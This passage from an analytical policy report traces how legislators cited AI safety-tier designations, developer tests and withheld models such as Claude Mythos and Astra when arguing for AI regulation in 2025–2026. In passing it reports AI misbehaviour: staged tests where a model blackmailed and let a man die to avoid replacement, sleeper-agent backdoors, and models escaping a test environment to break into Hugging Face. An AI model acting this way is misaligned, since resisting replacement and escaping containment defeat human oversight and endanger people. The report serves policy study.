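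Bores also treated the companies' statements as promises. On the night of the vote, he posted that developers had promised to keep people safe and that the bill "ensures they keep that promise" (O'Donnell Solutions, *Monday Morning Memo*, 2025). He said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill largely copied voluntary commitments companies had made to the Biden administration and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that their behaviour since then "didn't add up to those commitments". A safety tier is both a warning and a promise of this sort, but ASL-3 would have been an awkward example for Bores because Anthropic had kept its promise.

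By November the warnings had become very general. In the newspaper article *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and the union leader Wayne Spence (2025) warned of "new risks that no one should have to shoulder".

### The race to transformative AI

Bores made his fullest argument that autumn in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, published in Transformer. He started from what the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had said about themselves. By his account, they were in a race for transformative AI, and "every second counts". Transformative AI usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so in this debate the term is close in meaning to AGI.

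He described how the race would shorten safety testing. In his example, Company A tests its model for six months, while Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then tests its next model for only three months, and both companies later cut testing to two months and then to one. Bores wrote that laboratories were already shortening their evaluations.

Bores's argument requires only that companies are hurrying towards transformative AI, and he did not say that it was near. Companies will cut their testing even if they are wrong about how close it is, so a reader who thinks AGI is fifty years away can accept the whole argument. This reason for urgency is separate from any that a safety tier designation could provide.

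The two arguments are also in slight tension. In May and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted costly safeguards without being sure they needed them, which does not fit easily with a simple race to the bottom. Bores could reply that the pressure grows with each new model, and Anthropic had said much the same in its letter supporting SB 53. If he is right, designations will become less reliable as the race continues, because a company that tests for one month will miss things it would have found in six. The absence of a designation will then be poor evidence that a model is safe.

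Bores relied mostly on outside research as evidence of present danger. He cited work in *Science* on how models help non-experts understand the manufacture of risky pathogens, and the MIT classroom exercise that Bennett had also used. He also cited Hexstrike-AI, a tool for testing computer defences. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it against flaws that nobody had yet fixed. By then he could also have named two developers and given the dates and tiers of their designations, but he wrote only that developers "acknowledge that their models could enable catastrophic harms".

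| Date (2025) | Speaker and occasion | Company evidence | What the speaker inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Gounardes, press release | OpenAI's "on the cusp" forecast | Danger; also speed, but without company evidence |
| 12 June | Gounardes, Senate speech | Chief executives' warnings, including an op-ed from Anthropic | Danger, stated as a present fact |
| 31 July | Gounardes and Bores, press release | Altman's "warning lights" remark | Danger |
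| 21 August | Gounardes and Bores, press release | Companies' agreement to follow the EU code | That the rules were workable |
| Autumn | Bores, Transformer article | Laboratories' acknowledgement of catastrophic risk; their stated race | Danger; also pressure to cut testing |
| 19 December | Gounardes and Bores, press release | None | Speed, from experts' reports |

### The ten-year moratorium

While New York was finishing the RAISE Act, Congress was considering a measure that could have made it useless. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. In early June, Transformer reported, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply to get money from a federal broadband programme. The committee was trying to satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that are not really about the budget from bills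 the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new money a "fig leaf".

Though short, the record of designations supported a good argument against a ten-year ban. Anthropic's assessment of the weapons risk had changed in the three months between February and May, and the ban would have lasted forty times as long.

Transformer collected objections of other kinds. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, refused to vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines by destroying federalism". Her reference to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was the closest any legislator in the dispute came to a claim about AGI. A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the provision. Senator Bernie Sanders did cite a developer that week, but on employment. He cited a prediction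 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

Opponents of preemption could have argued from AGI without citing any safety tier. The same issue of Transformer quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at "maybe" 50 percent. On that estimate, Congress would have been stopping the states from regulating AI for the whole period in which AGI was about as likely as not to arrive. One executive's guess is thin evidence, but it is more relevant to AGI than ASL-3, which is about weapons.

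The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. In November, Republican leaders in Congress revived preemption and looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill. California had enacted SB 53 by then, which raised the possibility that Congress would override the states and adopt a similar law for the whole country.

### SB 53 as a national standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulating AI, opposed that outcome in a paper that month, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group came closer to citing designations than either of the New York sponsors had, though the paper does not mention ASL-3 or High. It wrote that in 2025 several companies had stated that their models "pose updated risks of enabling biological threats", and linked to a story in The Hill about OpenAI's upgraded safeguards and Perrigo's article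 in TIME about Claude Opus 4. It cited each as evidence that a leading developer had itself reported a greater biological risk.

The TIME article supports this only in part, because the designation it reported was precautionary. "Updated" is vague enough to be defensible, since the company had updated its assessment, but a congressional aide would probably read the sentence as a finding. The paper's next claim, that several companies had discovered people using their models for cyberattacks, is better supported. The group linked to reports about Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and those attacks had happened, whereas the biological risk was a judgement about what a novice might manage with a model's help.

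The group also counted some evidence twice. Before discussing the companies, it quoted the California working group's statement that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since March. The working group had based that statement largely on what the companies had reported, including Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.

All this supports a danger claim, and the group made no claim about AGI. It used the company evidence only to establish that catastrophic risk deserved attention. Its case against SB 53 depends on what the law leaves out:

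- **Verification.** The state has no systematic way to check compliance, and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
- **Standards.** A company could publish a framework that commits it to "essentially nothing".
- **Updating.** California passes hundreds of bills a year and can repair its law, but Congress can take years to amend one, so a federal agency would need the power to adjust the rules.
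- **Emergencies.** A company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

Tier designations are most relevant to the complaint about emergencies, which needs a qualification. SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments, as the group acknowledged, so a company that promises certain safeguards at a tier must apply them as long as the promise stands. The gap matters for developers that have promised little and for dangers that no framework foresaw.

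The complaint about updating includes an estimate of how long lawmaking takes, which speed claims usually lack. In the case of the RAISE Act, Bores told Tech Brew that he wrote the first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers for comment. He published the bill the following March, after a second round of comments, and amended it in May and June. After passing the bill, the legislature waited 180 days to deliver it to Governor Kathy Hochul, on 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). Hochul signed it ten days later.

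The RAISE Act took sixteen months to go from first draft to signature, in a state that Bores described as fast. He noted that New York passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27. During those sixteen months, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time and OpenAI made its first High designation in biology. This comparison somewhat overstates how far AI development outpaces legislation, because more than a third of the time fell between the bill's passage and its delivery to the governor, a wait that the governor and legislature could have shortened.

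### Leading the Future and the industry's case

Bores was also running for Congress in a Manhattan district. In November, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that his campaign would be its first target. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Tech Brew put the group's funds at $100 million, from venture capital firms and AI companies. Part of the industry was now paying to defeat Bores, who had said in July that the industry's leaders were making his case for him.

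The industry's two main objections to state laws like RAISE were that companies would face a patchwork of rules and that the burden would help China catch up. Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's role as "a major hub for AI innovation". The Software and Information Industry Association urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill.

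Bores conceded much of the argument against a patchwork of state laws. He told Tech Brew that fifty different sets of rules "forever" would not be good, and that he would consider it a failure if RAISE were still the only standard in five or ten years. He wanted states to experiment first and Congress to adopt what worked, so the remaining disagreement is about order. The industry's preference for a single national rule is reasonable if Congress acts soon, but if Congress overrides the states and then does nothing, there is no rule at all. The moratorium of June 2025 would have had that effect for ten years.

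On innovation, Bores pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules. The state imposed requirements on financial firms in 2017 and in 2019 extended data security duties to any business handling New Yorkers' information. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," he wrote in Transformer. The comparison is fair on regulatory burden, but banks have much more tying them to New York than AI developers do.

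The China argument is harder for Bores to answer because it starts from the same premise as his own, that AI developers are in a race. He concluded that competitors need a common minimum standard so that none of them gains by cutting corners. That works only among companies the law can reach, and New York cannot fine a laboratory in Hangzhou. The sponsors' best reply is that, if an American lead matters, the bill's security provisions help to keep it by protecting models from theft. Developers would have to disclose the theft of a dangerous model, and the final law makes them explain how they prevent such thefts.

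These are objections to the remedy, and their strength does not depend on whether Anthropic activated ASL-3. The sponsors had not cited any tier designation for opponents to rebut. One Assembly member, Lester Chang, did dispute the danger itself, telling Bores that the only threats he could see from AI were scams and the theft of secrets and money. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4, then three weeks old, was directly relevant to that doubt.

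Hochul signed the act on 19 December. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors listed several ways it went beyond SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, can issue regulations and must publish an annual report. Fines for repeat violations rise to $3 million.

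The office's power to issue regulations partly addresses the complaint about updating that Americans for Responsible Innovation had made against SB 53. But the group had also praised the June version of RAISE for barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and that ban is not among the terms the sponsors listed in December. Under the law they described, large developers must explain in detail how they assess and reduce risk, and must follow the plans they publish. As in California, the legal consequences of a designation then depend on the developer's own plan.

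## Congressional hearings before and after Claude Mythos, June 2025 to July 2026

On 25 June 2025, six days before the Senate voted to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safety tier to Claude Opus 4 a month earlier, and Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, was one of three witnesses. Members discussed AGI and asked Clark about alarming behavior by Anthropic's models in tests. But nobody mentioned ASL-3 or any other safety tier in the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

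### AGI at the China committee

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the machines were a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He also displayed a reported remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI. He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to conform to human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

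Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treated the hearing as a turning point, and thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quoted a description of it as "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The members took the subject seriously, though their only evidence so far was a film and a second-hand remark.

Clark avoided the term AGI and spoke of "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) wrote that it could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". When Darin LaHood, a Republican, asked whether there was a middle ground on the moratorium, Clark replied that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026 and that Congress needed to pass a federal framework. He told Seth Moulton, a Democrat, that the states should keep the option of acting if Congress did not pass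 one. Moulton hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes on the budget bill that week.

Clark was in effect making a claim about AGI without using the term, and Moulton used it in an ongoing legislative fight. The forecast was his company's expectation about its own industry. Clark did not base it on a designation or a test result, so members had to decide for themselves how far to trust it.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre, described one race with China for commercial dominance and another, "humanity against time", towards AI far beyond human ability. He thought the danger would start once an AGI-level system could build its own successors. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control, because he said members needed data on what AI systems could do. He did not mention that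 Anthropic and OpenAI were already grading their models on some of these risks.

### Blackmail and test scores

Members did bring up one developer test, the blackmail experiment on Claude Opus 4. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, described it and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because American companies did this kind of research and published it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said Anthropic had shown it was possible to plant such a "sleeper agent" in a model and that one of its teams would need about a month to test for one, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

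Krishnamoorthi raised a newer Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark confirmed the result and said the company had deliberately put the model in an extreme situation.

Anthropic had published the blackmail result and the ASL-3 decision when it launched the same model, so a member who had heard of one could easily have found the other. Choosing the blackmail had some logic, because ASL-3 addresses a person who misuses a model to make a weapon, while the experiment was about a model working against the people in charge of it, which is much closer to the plot of *The Matrix*. But a staged scenario is evidence of how a model may behave, and by itself is weak evidence of how capable the model is or how soon AGI will arrive. Clark connected the two questions when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its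 own research. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

In his written testimony, Clark reported many test results, mostly to show that the Chinese company DeepSeek was behind. On evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, DeepSeek's updated R1 model scored about 22 points out of 100, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 4 to be far below the ASL-3 threshold, but a member of Congress could reasonably have found its score frightening. Legislators can't tell from a score alone what level is too high, and a tier at least gives them the developer's opinion on that.

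Another set of results had more bearing on AGI because it roughly measured how close models had come to doing an AI engineer's work, though only on one task. Anthropic asked several models to speed up the training of a different AI model. The updated R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5 percent and Claude Opus 4 achieved 200 percent, while an experienced human engineer achieved 400 percent. Clark cited these figures as evidence of an American lead over DeepSeek.

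Clark also compared how often the models refused dangerous requests. Anthropic gave them 24 expert-level questions about weaponizing biology. R1 refused four, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. In a written question after the hearing, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, wrote that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, although the Claude 4 models had refused about half. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, repeated the figures without correcting her. He also wrote that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. At the hearing, he had said that DeepSeek's systems exhibited "the same risks" as American ones but lacked the safeguards. His September answer is considerably milder, and it shows why a claim that a model is dangerous needs evidence of its capabilities as well as its missing safeguards.

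Clark came closest to mentioning tiers when he complained that DeepSeek, unlike every leading American laboratory, had no published policy requiring it to test for dangerous capabilities and add guardrails. He treated such policies as a point in America's favour. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a response to a Trump administration strategy, made a similar argument and did cite ASL-3, giving its activation as an example of how responsible development and innovation "can coexist". Since Anthropic itself presented the designation to Washington as reassurance, it is less surprising that members of Congress did not treat it as a warning.

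### An early question about mandatory checks

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should face mandatory third-party checks, even if the third party only verified "the company's own standards". This was the question most relevant to safety tiers, because such a rule would have required an outsider to confirm Anthropic's reasons for placing Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 below it.

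The voluntary agreements between companies and the government covered tests for CBRN weapons and some kinds of cyberattack. Clark thought it was too early to decide whether voluntary testing was enough, and he wanted experts to agree on standard tests first. When Khanna asked for a timeline, Clark said ideally within a year, since powerful AI might arrive at the end of 2026.

Other members took the same forecasts as a reason to move faster. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to build superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether too much attention to safety would make America lose the race.

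Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist and the third witness, answered, "Absolutely." He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. Clark disagreed that there was a trade-off and pointed out that carmakers had enlarged their market by competing on airbags and seat belts.

It is hard to rebut Mahnken's argument by claiming that AGI is near, because if AGI is coming soon and will give its owner enormous power, that is a reason both to regulate it and to get there first. A member of Congress still has to judge whether losing control of the technology or losing the race is the greater danger. The ASL-3 designation could not have settled that question, although a legislator could have used it to show that a company had added strong safeguards and still released its best model.

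### Two hearings on 17 December 2025

Six months later a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biosecurity, the subject of both Anthropic's ASL-3 decision and OpenAI's High designation for ChatGPT agent. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the most detailed account of the evidence. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025) does not mention AGI or either designation.

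She relied on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Like California's working group, she noted that language models could outperform expert virologists on a virology test. On another test, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots, and the code they wrote worked in a real laboratory. But she also reported that models had not yet caught up with experts on a very hard exam covering more than a hundred subjects, and that they were still some way from working as independent computational biologists.

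Her account of uplift resembled the reasoning behind ASL-3. Companies could report their uplift test results to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but no federal law required them to. Naming the two designations would have strengthened this passage, because both companies had announced them voluntarily.

Pannu, however, was more worried about specialised biological models, which developers train on genetic sequences and similar data instead of ordinary text. Developers often released these models without basic safety assessments. She listed abilities that someone might misuse, such as designing new viral shells or genetic sequences that evade safety screening. A designation by Anthropic or OpenAI is no evidence about such models, so a legislator who relied on these designations could overlook them.

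Pannu asked Congress to let CAISI define which capabilities of biological models were concerning and review the list at least every six months. Test results would then determine the safeguards. If someone built a general model for designing working viruses, for example, the rules might forbid publishing its weights. This is how a safety tier works, except that the government would set the threshold. She and her colleagues had also drafted a five-level scheme for pathogen data, BDL-0 to BDL-4, with tighter controls on riskier data.

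She made a modest claim about the danger, saying she expected AI to play a growing part in serious biological risks "in the coming years", and cited the speed of progress as a reason to act in advance.

Few members took up the argument. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, had "very real concerns" about AI and bioweapons. But in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Pallone (2025) asked why Republicans could hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" and not on the measles outbreak then under way in at least 13 states. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025) made much the same complaint on behalf of the subcommittee's Democrats. Both also attacked President Trump's order of the previous week, in which he threatened to sue states that had passed AI safeguards and to withhold money from them.

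It was fair to call the threat "hypothetical" because it had not yet caused an attack. Precautionary evidence usually has this difficulty. Measles, by contrast, had already killed three people that year. Pallone was objecting to what the committee had neglected, so a company's statement that it could not rule out a danger would probably not have changed his priorities.

Republicans asked mostly about remedies and benefits. In the excerpts published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, Dan Crenshaw said members had talked a lot about "all sorts of scary things" and asked about the good ones. Diana Harshbarger asked whether there were early warning indicators of AI-enabled biological misuse. A safety tier designation is meant to give roughly this kind of warning, though about a model's capability rather than an attack in progress.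 The witness who answered her, a Mr McKnight, talked about sequencing DNA from samples taken at airports.

On the same day, two House Homeland Security subcommittees heard from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He testified that in September 2025 Anthropic had caught a group using Claude to spy on about 30 companies and governments, and that Anthropic believed the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's official record, includes Graham's estimate that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, or about as much as a team of ten people with one manager.

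Graham acknowledged that most of the break-ins failed, that Claude sometimes invented passwords or successes, and that the attackers used no new techniques. But the attack had happened, so he did not have to argue that a novice might one day manage it. His claim about how fast models were improving was better founded than most, because it came from one team giving models the same kinds of hacking tasks over several years. Two years earlier, models could not do most of the basic tasks, but by 2025 they were beating people in some competitions.

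Graham did not mention a tier or make a forecast about AGI in his spoken statement. In his written statement, he repeated Clark's date for a "country of geniuses". Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, had said in his opening remarks that the risks were "advancing faster than many of the frameworks and systems designed to manage them".

### Claude Mythos and the missing number

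In spring 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to a limited group so they could repair their systems first. Ogles put the group at roughly 50 large companies when he opened another cybersecurity hearing on 4 June. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

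Ogles told the subcommittee that the most advanced model "was judged too dangerous to release publicly". He did not say who had judged it, which made a company's decision sound a little like an official finding. No one at the hearing cited a safety tier for Mythos.

By then Anthropic's numbered levels had become less useful for this purpose, because the company had rewritten its policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, still uses ASLs, including ASL-3, to describe the protections on existing models, but it no longer sets out an ASL-4 for a later model to reach. For more capable future models, the company now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe.

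The thresholds remain, but without numbers. They cover help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that automates research. None of these obviously describes a model known for finding software flaws, so anyone who wanted to cite Mythos had to cite what Anthropic did with it instead.

The research threshold matters most for AGI claims. A model would reach it if it replaced all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company revised this definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not meet the second test if progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A legislator who waited for Anthropic to announce that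 a model had met this demanding standard might get very little notice before the changes they were worried about.

### The hearing of 4 June 2026

Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Ogles said the order directed the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models and design a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to them. Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat that day, credited models like Mythos with moving "even the president" to admit that AI posed security risks.

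Members of both parties treated Mythos as evidence of danger. Ogles asked his colleagues to imagine a Chinese state hacker using such a model inside American power and water systems. He added that, without the right safeguards, the same models could help someone through "the hardest steps of building a biological weapon". He was describing the kind of risk ASL-3 covers, but he did not name the tier or mention Anthropic's original statement that it could not be sure.

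Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, drew the most definite policy conclusion, that vetting should be mandatory, and thought it need not be onerous. He praised Anthropic for warning the government and letting defenders prepare, then asked what would have happened if the company had simply released the model or sold it to the highest bidder. Some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. He welcomed the executive order but objected that participation was voluntary, which left the country "crossing our fingers" that the next developer would behave as well. Ramirez also wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release.

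Jack Cable, who runs a software security company and used to work for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, accepted that models like Mythos were dangerous but opposed restricting access to them. He said they were "truly starting to rival or exceed humans on security tasks". He was still glad the order was voluntary, because he thought defenders would gain more from wide access than attackers would. "Restricting access only sets us back," he told the subcommittee. When Magaziner pressed him on what would stop a company from selling such a model to an enemy, Cable replied that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only a couple of months behind.

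Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He gave a longer estimate, saying the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to about four to six months. Either way, withholding a model gives defenders a few months, and how much that helps depends on how quickly they can fix vulnerabilities. By Cable's figures, developers had fixed only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos and disclosed.

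Cable took this as a reason to rewrite old software in safer programming languages, which can eliminate whole classes of flaw. Magaziner could have used the same number to argue for a longer head start. The two remedies are compatible, and the disagreement was mostly about whether the government should be able to require the delay. Cable's answer about open models doesn't address Magaziner's point very well, because even if rivals will catch up in a few months, a bank would much rather have those months.

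Sandra Joyce of Google offered another reason not to concentrate on one model. Google had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals had no access to the famous new models and had built their own software around an existing one. If Google was right, a rule that applied only to the most powerful models would miss some of the present danger.

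Meserole also said that Mythos's abilities "do not represent a sudden or discontinuous jump" and matched forecasts made more than a year earlier. He said it was the third model in a few years, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to surprise policymakers but not experts. He wanted companies and the government to share more information. This is a less alarming claim about speed, since a predictable trend can still be too fast for Congress. Ogles agreed that AI was advancing quickly while "Congress tends to move quite slowly", and wanted better communication so that each new release did not become an emergency.

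Ogles and Vince Fong, a California Republican, focused largely on China. Ogles wanted strong American open-weight models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. Fong warned that America would fall behind if it stopped making progress. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was more worried about the U.S. government. He pointed out that the order did nothing to stop the government from using its early access to hoard software flaws for spying.

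Nobody at the hearing argued that Mythos meant AGI was close. Ogles said the last thing anyone wanted was to create Skynet, but he was talking about surveillance.

### Anthropic's call for binding rules

On 10 June, less than a week after the hearing, Anthropic asked Congress for roughly what Magaziner had wanted. Quartz reported that the company proposed mandatory safety tests, review of the results by at least one independent evaluator, and government power to delay or block a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Existing state laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

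Fifty weeks earlier, Clark had told Khanna that it was too soon to decide whether voluntary testing was enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, all of which must meet legal safety standards. Clark had also used cars as an example, but to argue that companies would compete to be safe. This is a large change for one year, and it is consistent with Anthropic's forecast that the most powerful systems were about to arrive.

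The proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold in SB 53, if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. As Quartz described the plan, these figures determine who must test, regardless of a developer's own safety tiers. The four dangers the plan covers are biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. People who expect AGI soon worry most about the last two, so the rules would suit an argument about AGI, although the company did not base its case on one.

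Anthropic now wanted mandatory review, but Trump's order stopped short of requiring it. The company was in an awkward position to ask the administration for more, because the administration had put it on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### A numbered tier and a withheld model as evidence

| Date | Speaker | Main evidence | What the speaker inferred |
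| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 June 2025 | Krishnamoorthi | Anthropic's staged tests; a reported OpenAI remark; a film | AGI is a danger that Congress should prepare for |
| 25 June 2025 | Clark | Anthropic's forecast | AI comparable to AGI by late 2026 or early 2027 |
| 17 December 2025 | Pannu | Public benchmarks | Growing danger; also speed |
| 17 December 2025 | Graham | A real attack that used Claude; Anthropic's hacking tests | Present danger; also speed |
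| 4 June 2026 | Ogles | Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos | Present danger; also speed |
| 4 June 2026 | Magaziner | The same decision; what banks found with the model | Present danger, and a need for mandatory vetting |
| 4 June 2026 | Meserole | Earlier forecasts of hacking ability | Speed, without a sudden jump |

Mythos persuaded members in a way that ASL-3 had not, partly because it is easier to explain. To cite ASL-3 accurately, a member has to describe a company policy, a threshold for weapons and a decision made under uncertainty, whereas Mythos can be described as "too dangerous to release." That phrase also sounds like a stronger admission, because a company gives up more by keeping its best product off the market than by selling it with extra filters.

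Outsiders could also check some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos. A bank could run the model on its own software and see whether it found flaws. Magaziner's conversations with the banks were private, so the public had to take his word for what they had told him. His account was still better support for those claims than anyone outside Anthropic and its testers could give for the judgement behind ASL-3.

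The withheld model is the less useful precedent for writing a law, though, because it provides no definition. A statute can't require companies to hold back "models like Mythos" without defining the term, and ordinary models may have the same abilities by the following year. California had drawn on published thresholds for SB 53. The executive order and Anthropic's proposal had to use other criteria: the order uses classified measurements, and the proposal uses computing power and money. If the government keeps its measurements secret, legislators may have better evidence but be unable to quote it in public.

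Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos made one argument for legislation much clearer. Supporters of regulation could cite ASL-3 to argue that the law should hold a company to its promise, but after Mythos, Magaziner could ask about a company that had promised nothing. His argument works whether or not AGI is near, and it would apply even if Anthropic had been overcautious about Mythos, because the next developer might not be cautious enough.

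A model that is both withheld and graded against a published threshold would give legislators a clear story and a definition. OpenAI presented such a model in August 2026, in its first announcement about Astra.

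## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical threshold, August to September 2026

OpenAI's safety tiers belong to a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which gives two conditions for Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model has to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity, without human help.
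- It can devise a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish when someone has given it only a broad goal.

A model does not meet the Critical threshold if it can break into only badly defended systems or needs an expert to steer it, however much damage it might do. The threshold also concerns only what a model is able to do, not whether it would attack anything without being asked. In August and September 2026, legislators were worried mostly about such unprompted attacks.

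### Four weeks from "cannot rule out" to release

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using an unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. Astra, a newer model still in development, was not involved. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It had rated its previous models, including the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

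OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. Anthropic had previously made a broader commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections.

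A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. President Trump's June executive order had asked only for voluntary notice.

Some of OpenAI's other pauses were a response to the breach, not the designation. The company stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the breach while it made its training systems more secure. It held back some larger runs for future Astra versions longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. A speaker who says OpenAI halted training because a model reached Critical is therefore confusing the breach with the designation.

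By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the Critical designation it had made as a precaution. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that the software's makers did not know about. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into complete attacks.

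The experts' results matter most because the definition requires unknown flaws in well-defended systems. However, it requires them in many such systems, and OpenAI described only a few. OpenAI's account is still much better evidence for a legislator than the ASL-3 announcement was. The company stated a conclusion, gave examples, and was reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, who could confirm they were real.

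OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Some organisations got it immediately, and paying ChatGPT customers were to have it within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

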